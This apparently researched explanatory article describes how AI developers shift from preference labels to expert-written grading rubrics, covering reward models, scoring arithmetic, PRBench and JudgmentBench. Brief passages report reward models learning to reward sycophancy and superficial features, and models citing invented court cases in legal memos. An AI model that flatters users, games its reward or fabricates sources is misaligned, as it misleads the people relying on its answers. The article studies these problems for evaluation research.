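# How human oversight of AI changes when experts write grading criteria instead of labeling answers

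## What is the difference between labeling an answer and writing the criteria for it?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay people to show those systems what a good answer looks like. For several years most of this work was labeling, in which a worker read two or more answers to the same question and recorded which one was better. This record is called a preference label. Since about 2025 the same companies have also paid lawyers, physicians, bankers and other professionals to write down what an answer must contain and avoid before any answers are graded. The resulting list is called a rubric. Each statement in it is a criterion, which an answer either meets or does not meet, and the people who write or edit these statements are called criteria authors.

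*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "rubric" to educational measurement, where a rubric turns one teacher's private sense of quality into criteria a second teacher can apply. With AI, another language model usually applies the criteria.

### Preference labels and reward models

InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, is a clear example of the older method, labeling answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process in detail. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and through Scale AI, a data vendor (a company that recruits people to produce training and evaluation data and sells the data to AI developers). For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. Every pair of ranked answers yields one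 preference label, so four answers yield six labels and nine yield 36.

Nobody could rank all the answers a model produces during training, so OpenAI trained a second model to stand in for the contractors. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Where a contractor preferred answer *y_w* to answer *y_l* on prompt *x*, training adjusts the reward model *r* to make this quantity small:

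$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gap between two rewards therefore determines the probability that a contractor would pick the higher-scoring answer. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, and a gap of 1 means about 73%. Adding five to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a reward of 2.3 means nothing by itself. OpenAI then used the reward model's scores in reinforcement learning, which has a model produce answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

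Contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model trained on human labels to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. The labels were still noisy, since two contractors agreed on the better answer about 73% of the time.

OpenAI also had the contractors record on a checklist whether an answer made things up, gave harmful advice or ignored the instruction. But the checklist was the same for every prompt, and OpenAI used it to measure finished models, while the reward came from the rankings.

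### Where automatic checks stop

For some tasks, a developer can train a model without human opinion. A program can compare the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known result, or run the model's code against test cases. Researchers call training on these automatic checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and much of the recent progress in models' mathematical and programming ability depends on it.

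Two good lawyers advising a tenant on how to end a commercial lease might write memos with hardly a sentence in common. Comparing a model's memo with a reference answer (an ideal answer that an expert has written or approved) therefore does not help much, since a correct memo can use different words and a dangerous one can copy nearly all the right words but get the deadline wrong. A memo also can't be tested by running it, as code can. RAND, the American policy research institute, says that evaluators of open-ended tasks often have to choose between naïve automatic metrics and costly human grading.

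Preference labels can be used for such tasks, and developers relied on them for years. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that reward models need very many comparisons and learn to favor superficial features such as length, formatting and the habits of particular labelers. They work at Scale AI, which sells expert-written data, so their criticism should be given somewhat less weight. But researchers at OpenAI have much the same concern about their own reward models. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that these models can learn to reward sycophancy and stylistic preferences that nobody meant to teach.

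A rubric falls between the two methods. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a verifiable reward is a rubric with a single criterion ("the final result matches the known one"). The memo needs more criteria, and a reader able to tell whether a page of prose meets each of them. By about 2023, language models could do this passably. A model used this way is called an LLM judge.

Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, guided AI feedback with written principles but used the same principles for every prompt. By 2024, written rules were serving directly as rewards for safe behavior, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026). HealthBench, a medical test released in 2025, used 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians to cover 5,000 conversations. That July, *Rubrics as Rewards* used the same kind of criteria for training, and PRBench,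 a comparable benchmark for law and finance, followed in November.

By mid-2026, rubric-based training was "increasingly becoming the default recipe" for open-ended tasks, according to *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* by Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), who also work at Scale AI. The academic surveys list dozens of such methods, so the trend in published research is real, but it is much harder to tell from outside what share of training inside the leading laboratories uses rubrics.

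### How a rubric becomes a score

Every criterion carries a weight, the number of points it adds when an answer meets it. Some weights are negative. A negative criterion describes a fault, and an answer "meets" it by committing the fault. One example from Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, is "The response discusses IRC Section 355", attached to a question on which that part of the US tax code has no bearing. The LLM judge decides yes or no for each criterion, and the usual scoring rule, which Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, set out in general form, is then simple arithmetic:

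$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{sum of the weights of the criteria the answer meets}}{\text{sum of the positive weights}}$$

Suppose a lawyer has written four criteria for the lease question, and a model writes a memo that gets the deadline right, gives sensible advice on delivery and cites one invented court case.

| Criterion | Weight | Does the memo meet it? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the deadline for giving notice | +10 | Yes | 10 |
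| Explains what the tenant owes for staying past the end date | +6 | No | 0 |
| Recommends a delivery method that leaves proof of receipt | +4 | Yes | 4 |
| Cites a court decision that does not exist | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The positive weights add up to 20, so the memo scores (10 + 4 − 8) / 20 = 0.30. Without the invented case it would have scored 0.70.

A bad enough answer can score below zero. A memo that gets only the delivery advice right and invents a case scores (4 − 8) / 20 = −0.20. Developers usually limit scores to the range from 0 to 1, but they do so at different stages of the calculation. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) applies the floor to each dimension of each answer, on a scale of 0 to 100, and also allows half credit on some criteria. Akyürek and colleagues average over all the prompts first and then apply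 the floor. For the two memos, that gives 0.05, whereas applying the floor to each memo first would give 0.15. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, keeps negative scores on the ground that a wrong answer padded with fabrications misleads people and is worse than an unhelpful one.

The wording of a criterion also affects the score. If the penalty is reworded as a reward, so that the memo earns 8 points if it "cites no invented decisions", the positive weights add up to 28 and the same memo scores 14 / 28 = 0.50. A blank page scores 8 / 28, or 0.29, because it contains no invented decisions. Gunjal and colleagues phrase their penalties in this positive form. Akyürek and colleagues use negative weights for their main results, but also offer a second formula that gives 0.50 under either wording. Rubric scores from different papers are therefore not on a common scale,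 even when the papers describe their method in nearly the same words.

The rule also has a cruder limitation, which Dhole and colleagues emphasize. It adds up criteria as if they were independent, but sometimes one fault should outweigh everything else. In their example, a patient is allergic to penicillin, and the scoring needs a special branch for an answer that recommends amoxicillin without a warning. The lease memo loses 8 points for the invented case but still gets credit for its good advice, whereas a senior lawyer might well reject the whole memo. Dhole and colleagues also note that a criterion like "appropriately recommends urgent care" seems clear but leaves the judge to decide what "appropriately" covers, so the score depends partly on the judge.

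Testing ends with the score, but training uses the score as a rubric reward, with the rubric taking the place of the reward model. The model writes a batch of answers to one prompt, the judge scores each against the rubric, and the update makes the answers that beat the batch average more likely.

### What a preference label records about the same memo

A second lease memo explains what the tenant owes for staying on and how to deliver the notice. It contains nothing made up, but it leaves out the deadline. It scores (6 + 4) / 20 = 0.50 on the rubric. A labeler compares the two memos and prefers the second.

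The label records only that preference. It doesn't record the invented case or the missing deadline, and it would have been the same if the labeler had simply liked the second memo's headings. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that pairwise comparison "collapses all evaluation criteria into a single comparison". With thousands of labels, a reward model may still learn to penalize invented cases, provided that labelers look the cases up, which many will not have time to do.

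Rubric scores convert easily into preferences (0.50 beats 0.30), but recovering criteria from preferences is hard. Sodhi and colleagues attempted it by training a model to write rubrics that would reproduce a reward model's choices. For one group of users, the rubrics matched about 76% of the choices on new pairs. The recovered criteria revealed preferences that no one had written down as goals. One rubric rewarded concrete deliverables "even if minor inaccuracies" came with them, and a reward model for web pages gave a higher score to the better-looking of two pages although its buttons were broken.

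However, a label can reflect objections that no one foresaw. If a labeler dislikes a memo's condescending tone, for instance, the label can record that dislike without recording the reason. The four-line rubric doesn't mention tone, so a condescending memo loses no points. The lawyer who wrote the rubric also decided, before seeing either memo, that an invented case outweighs a good deal of correct advice. Another lawyer who read both memos might prefer the one that gets the deadline right.

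### Who does the work

Several jobs make up the supply chain for rubric data:

- Prompt writers supply the tasks, ideally questions of the sort that clients bring them.
- Criteria authors write the rubric for each task and set the weights.
- Rubric reviewers, often other experts in the same field, check the criteria and correct or return the weak ones.
- Reference-answer writers produce or approve the ideal answer, the "golden output" in industry language.
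- Graders read answers and decide which criteria each one meets. LLM judges do this in bulk, and people do it to check the judges or where a project wants human ratings.

In practice, one person often does several of these jobs, though rubric writing exists as a named specialty. Mercor, one of the larger data vendors, listed a contractor role called *JSON-fluent & Rubrics Expert*. In *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, Josh Dzieza reports that a former content marketer called Katya joined a project where hundreds of people were already inventing prompts, writing the chatbot's ideal responses, and then writing detailed checklists of what made those responses ideal.

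Labeling is still in use. In March 2026 Sodhi and colleagues wrote that reward models trained on "millions of human preference judgments" still shape what OpenAI's models learn to do. Many workers do both kinds of task, sometimes within an hour. For example, the assessment for Mercor's *Audio Generalist Evaluator Expert* role asks applicants to critique a model's response, then critique some rubric criteria, then draft their own. Others apply a rubric without writing one. Nieman Lab reported on Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist who rates chatbot responses against a rubric on the platform Outlier.

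### One pair of answers, or all of them

A preference label applies to one pair of answers, while a criterion applies to every answer graded with it, including answers that models write after the criterion is finished.

In Rezaei and colleagues' standard rubric-training setup, the model writes 16 answers to each prompt and goes through the prompts five times, so the judge grades 80 answers per prompt, or about a million across 12,519 medical prompts. The judge applies a criterion written for a single prompt 80 times, and would apply one that a developer attached to every prompt about a million times.

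Labels also affect the scores of answers no labeler has seen, because the reward model that learns from the labels scores those answers too. But the model learns from a great many labels, so one careless label usually has little effect. The judge receives a criterion as its author wrote it, including any mistakes.

Vendors make much larger claims. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Foody, the chief executive of Mercor, says the poets who write rubrics and model responses are paid well because a model taught something once can apply it "across billions of users". Foody is selling this work, and his figure counts the people who use a model, not the answers a criterion has graded. Whether a lesson from 80 graded answers to one lease question carries over to the next tenant's lease depends on how well the model generalizes, which the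 person who wrote the criterion can't control.

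## What expertise does writing criteria take?

PRBench, Scale AI's law and finance benchmark, is a useful example of what writing criteria involves because Scale published both the rubrics and the instructions it gave the people who wrote them. Akyürek and colleagues recruited 182 professionals for it. The lawyers all had a law degree, and the finance professionals had a master's degree, a CFA charter (a qualification for investment analysts) or at least six years of experience. Scale also checked their résumés and gave them a qualification test. The professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, with 10 to 30 per task.

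### How PRBench's authors worked

An author began by writing the prompt. Scale wanted questions that the authors or their clients would really ask, and discouraged exam-style ones. In about 30% of the tasks, the author built up the facts in a conversation of up to ten turns with a model before asking the main question.

The writer then drafted the criteria, giving each one of six severity levels and then a weight from that level's range. A "critically important" criterion (8 to 10 points) covers something the answer fails without. An "important" one (4 to 7) makes the answer materially better, and a "slightly important" one (1 to 3) is a nice extra. The three levels for faults mirror these with negative weights, down to −10 for an error that makes the whole answer invalid or harmful. Scale wanted to make the weights less erratic, presumably because two lawyers will more readily agree that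 a point is essential than that it deserves a 9 rather than a 7.

A second expert in the same field reviewed and edited the rubric and sent comments to its author. Software then checked the criteria against Scale's rules, and reviewers read a random sample. Finally, experts who had not written the task marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree" and gave a short reason. They agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

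The 93.9% figure is high, but Scale sells this kind of data, and the validators had a fairly easy task. They judged whether an existing criterion was accurate, relevant and well constructed. They didn't write their own rubrics for the same prompts, so the figure doesn't measure how much two experts' rubrics would differ if written independently. Even a 6.1% rejection rate means that a typical PRBench rubric, with 16 or 17 criteria, contains about one that another expert in the field would reject.

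The rules for the criteria are short:

- A criterion must be correct and precise. (Scale's word for this is "constructive".)
- The criteria must not overlap, and together they must cover everything that a perfect answer would contain.
- Each criterion must be atomic, which means that it tests exactly one thing.
- It must be objective, so that the verdict is yes or no and most readers would give the same one.
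- It must be self-contained, with everything the grader needs to know written into it.

If two criteria overlap, an answer loses points twice for one mistake. The last rule exists because the LLM judge applies the criteria one at a time and may lack much of their author's knowledge of the subject.

### From a remark in the margin to a list of criteria

One of PRBench's legal prompts asks for the best way to defend a New Hampshire man before trial. A police officer searched the man's house without a warrant, and the man filmed the officer on his phone from his own driveway without telling the officer. The officer arrested him, and he was indicted for felony wiretapping because the video had sound.

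A supervising lawyer who read a weak answer to this might write in the margin, "Doesn't really explain why he was allowed to film." A colleague would know what that meant, but as a grading criterion, "The response explains why the client was allowed to film" is close to useless. An LLM judge would probably pass any confident paragraph on the subject, even one based on the wrong law. Each grader would have to decide what counts as explaining. The defense also has at least two separate grounds, one in the Constitution and one in the wording of the state's wiretapping statute, so an answer that gave only one would get either full marks or nothing.

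The PRBench author broke the same thought into pieces, some of which appear here in paraphrase.

| What the answer must do | Weight |
|---|---|
| Cite *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a 2011 federal appeals decision, as the governing law | +10 |
| State that people may record police at work in public, within reasonable limits | +10 |
| Point out that a driveway is often open to public view and hearing | +7 |
| State that the statute protects speech only if there is a reasonable belief that nobody will intercept it | +8 |
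| State that the offense requires a knowing intent to break the wiretapping law | +8 |

A judge that knew no New Hampshire law could check each of these against the text of an answer, because the criteria now contain the legal knowledge that the supervising lawyer would have used while reading. To write them, the author had to know the leading case, notice that the driveway matters, and decide that the case deserves 10 points and the driveway 7.

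Even this rubric, which Scale chose to print as a sample, doesn't quite follow the rules. At least four of its criteria turn on the same idea, that the officer could not reasonably expect privacy, so an answer that misses the idea pays for it several times. A sample rubric from finance has a criterion worth 10 points that requires all four of a list of steps, and an answer with three of them earns nothing. Both authors were qualified, and their rubrics had been through review. (There are whole catalogues of such defects, which belong with the discussion of errors.)

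Criteria this specific do seem to help LLM judges. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of office work, contrasts the question "is this a good PIP?" (a performance improvement plan, which employers give to struggling staff) with the criterion "are all PIP goals solitary?" Its design follows a 2024 OpenAI finding that language models classify specific claims more accurately than they rate overall quality. In *RubricRAG* (2026), several Qwen models acting as judges picked the better of two medical answers more often with criteria written for that question than with general criteria or none. The same paper calls writing such criteria for every question "tedious and cognitively demanding", even for an expert, and Chen and colleagues call the cost prohibitive.

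### Knowing the field

Writing the wiretapping rubric took legal knowledge, the ability to put one's own judgment into words, and some skill at designing a measuring instrument. A person can be strong in one of these and weak in another, and Scale's entry requirements mostly concern the law.

The need for field knowledge is the easiest to demonstrate. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked five dietitians and five math teachers to write criteria for chatbot answers in their fields, and asked ten lay people who had used such services to do the same. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian required the answer to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the values for fiber and protein. A lay participant wanted the answer to list every ingredient and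 all the nutrition facts. The lay criterion is sensible and might well make the answer more useful, but an answer could meet it and still recommend the wrong cereal. Writing a criterion that catches that mistake requires knowing how much added sugar is too much and how much fiber and protein is enough.

### Putting tacit knowledge into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognize a friend's face in a crowd without being able to list the features they use. Knowledge that people can use but struggle to state is called tacit knowledge. Much professional judgment seems to be tacit. An experienced litigator may see within a page that a brief is weak but need an hour to work out why.

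Teachers and examiners had trouble with rubrics long before AI developers did. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on grading that describes two difficulties. Graders' overall impression of an essay influences their scores on the individual criteria, which education researchers call a halo effect. Fixed criteria can also miss qualities that experienced graders recognize but find hard to list in advance, such as analytical depth or persuasiveness. A rubric author may not notice that they have left such a quality out, because they take it into account automatically when they read essays in the ordinary way.

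Showing directly that experts leave things out is hard, because someone has to know what they omitted. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried to do so in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* by comparing two descriptions of how expert math tutors respond to children's mistakes. The first came from earlier researchers, who had interviewed four expert tutors and condensed the interviews into a three-step method. For the second, Cho and her colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the transcripts of 320 tutoring exchanges, including expert tutors' written replies to each mistake, and told it to extract the experts' way of thinking. They then trained people with no experience of math tutoring on one of the two descriptions, with about 90 people in each group, and scored their replies to new mistakes from 0 to 10. The group trained on the description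 drawn from the experts' behavior came about half a point closer to the experts' own scores than the group trained on the one drawn from interviews.

The title somewhat overstates this result. Most of the advantage was in how caring the replies were, and there was no significant difference in how useful they were. In GPT-4o's version, tutors had to acknowledge the child's effort and finish with encouragement. In the interview version, encouragement was only one of ten options within a step. It seems the experts encouraged children routinely and didn't think to make it a step. However, GPT-4o also included the child's confidence and motivation in its steps when it had seen no transcripts, and it did the scoring. Some of what it appeared to extract from the experts may have been its own preference.

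Inferring criteria from what experts do also has limits. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) at the Japanese company Sakana AI describe expert criteria as often "tacit, undocumented, and difficult to elicit directly", and try to infer them from reviewers' margin comments on drafts. They test an inferred rubric by having a model use it to predict reviewers' comments on new drafts. For reviews of research proposals, the predictions scored 3.00 out of 10 without a rubric and 3.42 with the refined one, a gain that is small next to the variation between runs. The rubric missed most of what those reviewers were going by. The gains on several other tasks were much larger, but the researchers had generated the comments for those tasks from existing rubrics, so there was a clear set of criteria to find.

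### Designing a measuring instrument

Someone who knows the field and can explain their judgment still has to write criteria for a language model, which will apply them literally to answers that nobody has seen yet.

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes experienced educators writing criteria for the first time. One of the researchers spent twelve weeks in 2025 inside a university team that was building a chatbot to advise instructors on their teaching. The developers had drafted some criteria from advice they found online and could see that these were generic. One developer guessed that he or she would rate the draft six out of ten and that experts could raise it to nine. The team held three workshops, each with two experts, to improve the draft.

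The experts knew what they wanted from the chatbot, and they kept grading its replies when their job was to evaluate the criteria that another model, the judge, would use to grade them. "It took me a minute to figure out what we were actually doing," one said. None of the confusion came from a lack of knowledge about teaching. Where the judge's scores differed from their own, the experts tried to fix the criteria's wording, but they couldn't rerun the judge to see whether the new wording worked. In the end they made only minor edits. This was one small project at one university, and a vendor's experts will have had more practice.

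People who design tests for a living judge an instrument by its reliability and its validity. The reliability of a rubric is the degree to which repeated gradings with it agree. PRBench offers a measurement. Two experts independently graded answers from two models on 101 tasks, and Akyürek and colleagues computed Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed rate of agreement $p_o$ for the rate $p_e$ that two people would reach by chance:

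$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two experts reached 0.589. If about half of the verdicts were "yes", they agreed on roughly 79% of the criteria and gave opposite verdicts on about one in five, even though the writers had made the criteria as objective as they could and others had checked them. The LLM judge that Scale later used agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other (0.603).

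Validity is the degree to which a rubric measures the quality it is meant to measure, and a perfectly reliable rubric can have very little of it. In the tutoring study, for example, Cho and colleagues adopted a definition of "usefulness" from earlier research and noticed that it did not penalize a tutor for simply giving the child the answer. Graders could all have correctly agreed that such a reply met the definition, even though a teacher would not have called it good tutoring. Cho and colleagues therefore added a sentence about helping children to correct themselves.

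Other decisions in test design have no obvious counterpart in a lawyer's or a teacher's normal work. The technical lead of the chatbot team looked for criteria on which nearly every answer got a perfect score and considered dropping them, since they didn't help distinguish one model from another. Dropping them is sound practice when comparing two finished models, but it could do harm in training, because a criterion that every answer already meets may be what keeps the model from losing the behavior later. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a checklist for teams that use LLM judges, includes questions about how a team chose its criteria, how it validated them and what they miss. An expert in contract law would not necessarily be able to answer any of these.

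### Criteria that change during grading

One way to find out what a rubric misses is to use it. The trouble is that using it also changes the author's mind.

Shreya Shankar and colleagues named this effect "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine people who built software with language models write checks for a simple task, in which GPT-3.5 picked out well-known people, companies and other entities from a set of tweets. Two participants began with the rule that everything the model picked out must be a proper noun. After reading some outputs, both wanted to relax the rule so that only most of the entities had to be. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of mistake they had not thought of. One gave bad grades to outputs that no longer seemed bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. The researchers describe a catch-22, in which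 participants needed criteria to grade outputs but had to grade outputs to discover their criteria.

That study used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, and its participants were programmers working on a toy problem. But the finding is more about people than models, and it also appears among professionals. Szymanski and colleagues had dietitians and math teachers write criteria twice, once after reading only the prompt and once after reading three chatbot answers to it. Some of the second-round additions were clear improvements. One dietitian saw an answer about weight loss that recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, and added a criterion against both.

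Other additions are harder to interpret. After seeing answers, the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 criteria about visual formatting and 4.2 about whether the text was easy to understand. They had written none of either kind beforehand. The math teachers likewise went from no formatting criteria to an average of 1.8. After reading answers with clear lists and headings, one dietitian wanted a bulleted list of foods under each recommendation. The dietitians may have always cared about clear layout and only now remembered to say so, or they may have picked up a liking for the style of three particular chatbots. Szymanski and colleagues raise the second possibility, which they call overfitting, a machine learning term for fitting a rule too closely to the examples at hand. They recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any answers and revise them afterwards if there is time.

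PRBench had experts write their rubrics after their conversations with the models, and some of the criteria reflect this. One criterion in the wiretapping rubric takes points off any answer that mentions a case called *State v. Gerring*. A lawyer would be unlikely to think of that case from the question alone, so most likely a model had cited it and the expert wanted to stop the next one from doing the same. A criterion like this is excellent for catching a mistake that has already happened, but it doesn't penalize the model in training for citing some other irrelevant case.

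Some drift in the criteria is probably unavoidable, and an author who never changed a criterion after seeing answers would do a worse job. Developers can keep a record of the changes. *LLJ Cards* asks whether a team changed its criteria after adjusting the judge, and when it stopped changing them.

### Comparing instead of scoring

Experts may not need to spell out their criteria at all. In comparative judgment, graders only say which of two pieces of work is better, and a statistical model combines many such choices into a ranking. The method builds on the work of the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people compare two things more reliably than they rate one thing alone. Education researchers have since used it for essays and other work that is hard to score. Labelers of preference data make the same kind of comparison, though usually to train a model and not to measure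 quality.

Yang and colleagues compared the two methods directly in law. They took 30 tasks from a private benchmark owned by Harvey, which makes AI tools for law firms, along with the rubrics Harvey's legal experts had written for them. The tasks included drafting a reply to a summary judgment brief and explaining to a client what a merger agreement forbids before closing. For each task, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels of quality, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The researchers set the level by prompting for more or less analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. They used 50 versions of each answer so that no result would depend on a single unusually good or bad draft.

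The graders were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. Eleven took part through the pro bono programs of the two large American firms where they worked, and 40 came through the data vendor Snorkel AI. Each lawyer alternated between scoring three answers with the rubric on one task and comparing three answers in pairs on the next. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences. The researchers then checked how well each method recovered the intended order of the three levels.

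| | Comparative judgment | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Share of individual comparisons won by the better answer | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per evaluation, in minutes | 1.92 | 4.73 |

The rank correlation uses all the lawyers' judgments on a task together. For three levels without ties it comes down to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + d_3^2}{4}$$

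where each *d* is the distance between a level's intended place and the place that the lawyers' combined judgments gave it. The right order gives 1, a swap of two neighbors gives 0.5, and the reverse order gives −1. Orders drawn at random average 0. By this measure the comparisons came close to a perfect result, and the rubrics did little better than shuffling the answers.

The win rate in the second row is far less dramatic because the first row pools the judgments of many lawyers. About 17 lawyers judged each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer is right 67% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of the 17 will be right about 93% of the time. Pooling can't correct a rubric that tends to give the weaker answer more points, because adding graders makes the wrong order more likely. The first row is the relevant one for someone who wants to rank models with many graders,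 while the second is a better guide to how far to trust a single lawyer's opinion.

When the researchers compared answers of different quality one criterion at a time, both answers earned the same points in about three-quarters of the comparisons. Most criteria in a sample of five of the rubrics concerned completeness. An excellent memo may mention mostly the same required points as an intermediate one but handle them better, and a criterion of the form "mentions X" can't detect that difference. Leaving out penalties made little difference in the lawyers' scores, so penalties don't explain the rubrics' poor results there. Commercial interest doesn't obviously explain the finding either, since one author works at Harvey, whose own rubrics did poorly.

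### How much of the advantage was length?

JudgmentBench tests the most serious doubt about its own results, which concerns answer length. In 99.3% of the original pairs, the answer that was supposed to be better was also longer. A lawyer who always picked the longer memo would have chosen the intended answer more often than any human grader in the study.

So the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 more comparisons. They kept each excellent answer as it was and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than it. On these pairs, the lawyers had originally preferred the excellent answer 70.3% of the time. Now they preferred it 43.7% of the time. To separate length from everything else, Yang and colleagues assume that being longer helped the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurt it. With *L* for the effect of length and *Q* for all other differences,

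$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

which gives *L* = 0.133 and *Q* = 0.070. Length thus accounts for about 66% of the preference advantage above chance. The uncertainty is wide, from roughly 44% to 94%.

With length balanced out, the lawyers would have preferred the excellent answer about 57% of the time, close to the rubrics' 54%. This comparison is rough because the two numbers come from different sets of pairs and nobody rescored the rewritten answers with the rubrics. It suggests that the real gap between the methods is much smaller than the one between 0.908 and 0.150. But length is not always a distraction in legal work. A memo that covers the exceptions will be longer than one that ignores them, and a lawyer can rightly prefer it for that reason. The rewritten answers may also have gained some substance as they got longer.

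A second limit is that the quality levels came from prompts. The prompt moved all six qualities up or down together, whereas a real associate's memo might be thorough but badly organized, or elegant but wrong on one point. The most senior lawyers, with 20 years or more in practice, were the worst at recovering the intended order by comparison (56%, against 75% for the few with three years or less). These groups are small, but the result might mean that what a model produces when told to be excellent differs somewhat from what a senior partner considers excellent.

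The lawyers applied rubrics that other people had written, so JudgmentBench doesn't test how well lawyers write criteria. It also can't show whether a weakness lies in rubrics in general or in these 30. Some were very short (one had only two criteria), and a different author might have written criteria that distinguished the three levels. An experiment could test this by having several experts write rubrics for the same tasks and comparing how well each rubric ranks the answers. The researchers released their data partly so that others can try new rubrics on it.

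### What a rubric shows that a preference does not

Yang and colleagues argue that a rubric can show why one answer scored higher than another, and that an outsider can audit it criterion by criterion. These advantages don't depend on rubrics ranking answers better. The study trained no models, so it doesn't show which method produces a better reward for training.

The researchers' own analysis shows how rubric scores can be easier to diagnose than overall preferences. They also had GPT-5.4 grade the answers with the rubrics, and the better answer won only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. Because the scores were broken into separate parts, the researchers could look for the cause. GPT-5.4 gave the better answers more positive points, as it should, but then cancelled the gain with penalties. Removing the penalties improved the ranking substantially. To explain the lawyers' preferences,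 the researchers had to generate new answers and collect another 300 judgments, and they still can't say how much of the effect of length was due to quality.

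## Who decides what counts as a good answer?

The lawyer who wrote the lease rubric decided that a memo loses 8 points for citing an invented court case. That decision affects a model only because other people chose to ask about leases, let lawyers set the weights, hired this lawyer, picked an LLM judge and trained the model on the scores. Evaluative authority, the power to settle what counts as a good answer, is therefore divided among several parties, and the developer usually makes the first and last decisions.

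### What each party can settle

The developer chooses the subjects it will pay for, writes or approves the instructions, and accepts or rejects the finished data. These choices can limit what an expert can express. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical benchmark that Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, built with 141 physicians. After a pilot and discussions with medical experts, Alibaba's team fixed every rubric at exactly 30 criteria and gave each criterion the same weight. A physician who thought one omission was far more dangerous than another could not reflect that in the score. The team also dropped the cases on which answers from three existing models scored above 50%, so the models would have scored higher on the physicians' original selection.

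The vendor turns the developer's order into guidelines, assigns reviewers and decides who stays on the project. On PRBench, for example, a lawyer who called a criterion "slightly important" could not give it a weight of 5, and a second expert could then edit the rubric.

Within these limits, the expert who writes the criteria decides what they say and how much each one counts. This gives the expert real power, because nobody else in the process is likely to know, for example, which appeals decision governs the filming of police in New Hampshire.

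The LLM judge interprets the criteria when it grades each answer. Across 82,500 verdicts in ClinConsensus, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, while two groups of physicians who read the same answers marked 51.0% and 54.3%. Using GPT-5.1 as the judge therefore lowered scores by 14 to 17 points compared with the physicians' grading, even though the criteria were the same. Alibaba's team made GPT-5.1 its main judge partly because it was strict.

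Finally, the training team decides how to combine the verdicts, which can change the answer that training favors even when the lawyer's criteria and the judge's verdicts stay the same. Under the lawyer's weights, the lease memo with the invented case scores 0.30 and the memo that omits the deadline scores 0.50, so training favors the second. If the team drops the penalties, perhaps because it finds them unreliable, the scores become 0.70 and 0.50, and training favors the memo with the invented case. If the team instead gives zero to any answer with an invented source, training again favors the memo that omits the deadline.

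### Labelers also worked to instructions

Developers had most of this control when they were buying preference labels. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, asks why a developer should follow a labeler's judgment at all. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT.) Coyne, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, distinguishes three possible reasons:

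- **Extension:** The labeler stands in for the developer's own staff, who don't have time to judge every answer.
- **Evidence:** The labeler knows something that the staff don't, either about the subject or about what people in general think.
- **Authority:** The labeler has some right to decide, as one of a group that represents the public.

InstructGPT is a clear case of researchers extending their own judgment through contractors. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the labeling instructions and answered contractors' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. They also tested applicants on how often their labels matched the researchers' own, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement, so applicants with a different idea of a good answer were less likely to be hired.

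Other developers gave workers more discretion. In research that Anthropic published in 2022, the researchers mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter workers by agreement. Coyne classes this as evidence, although the researchers also ran a chat channel for discussing hard cases, which would have reintroduced some of their own views.

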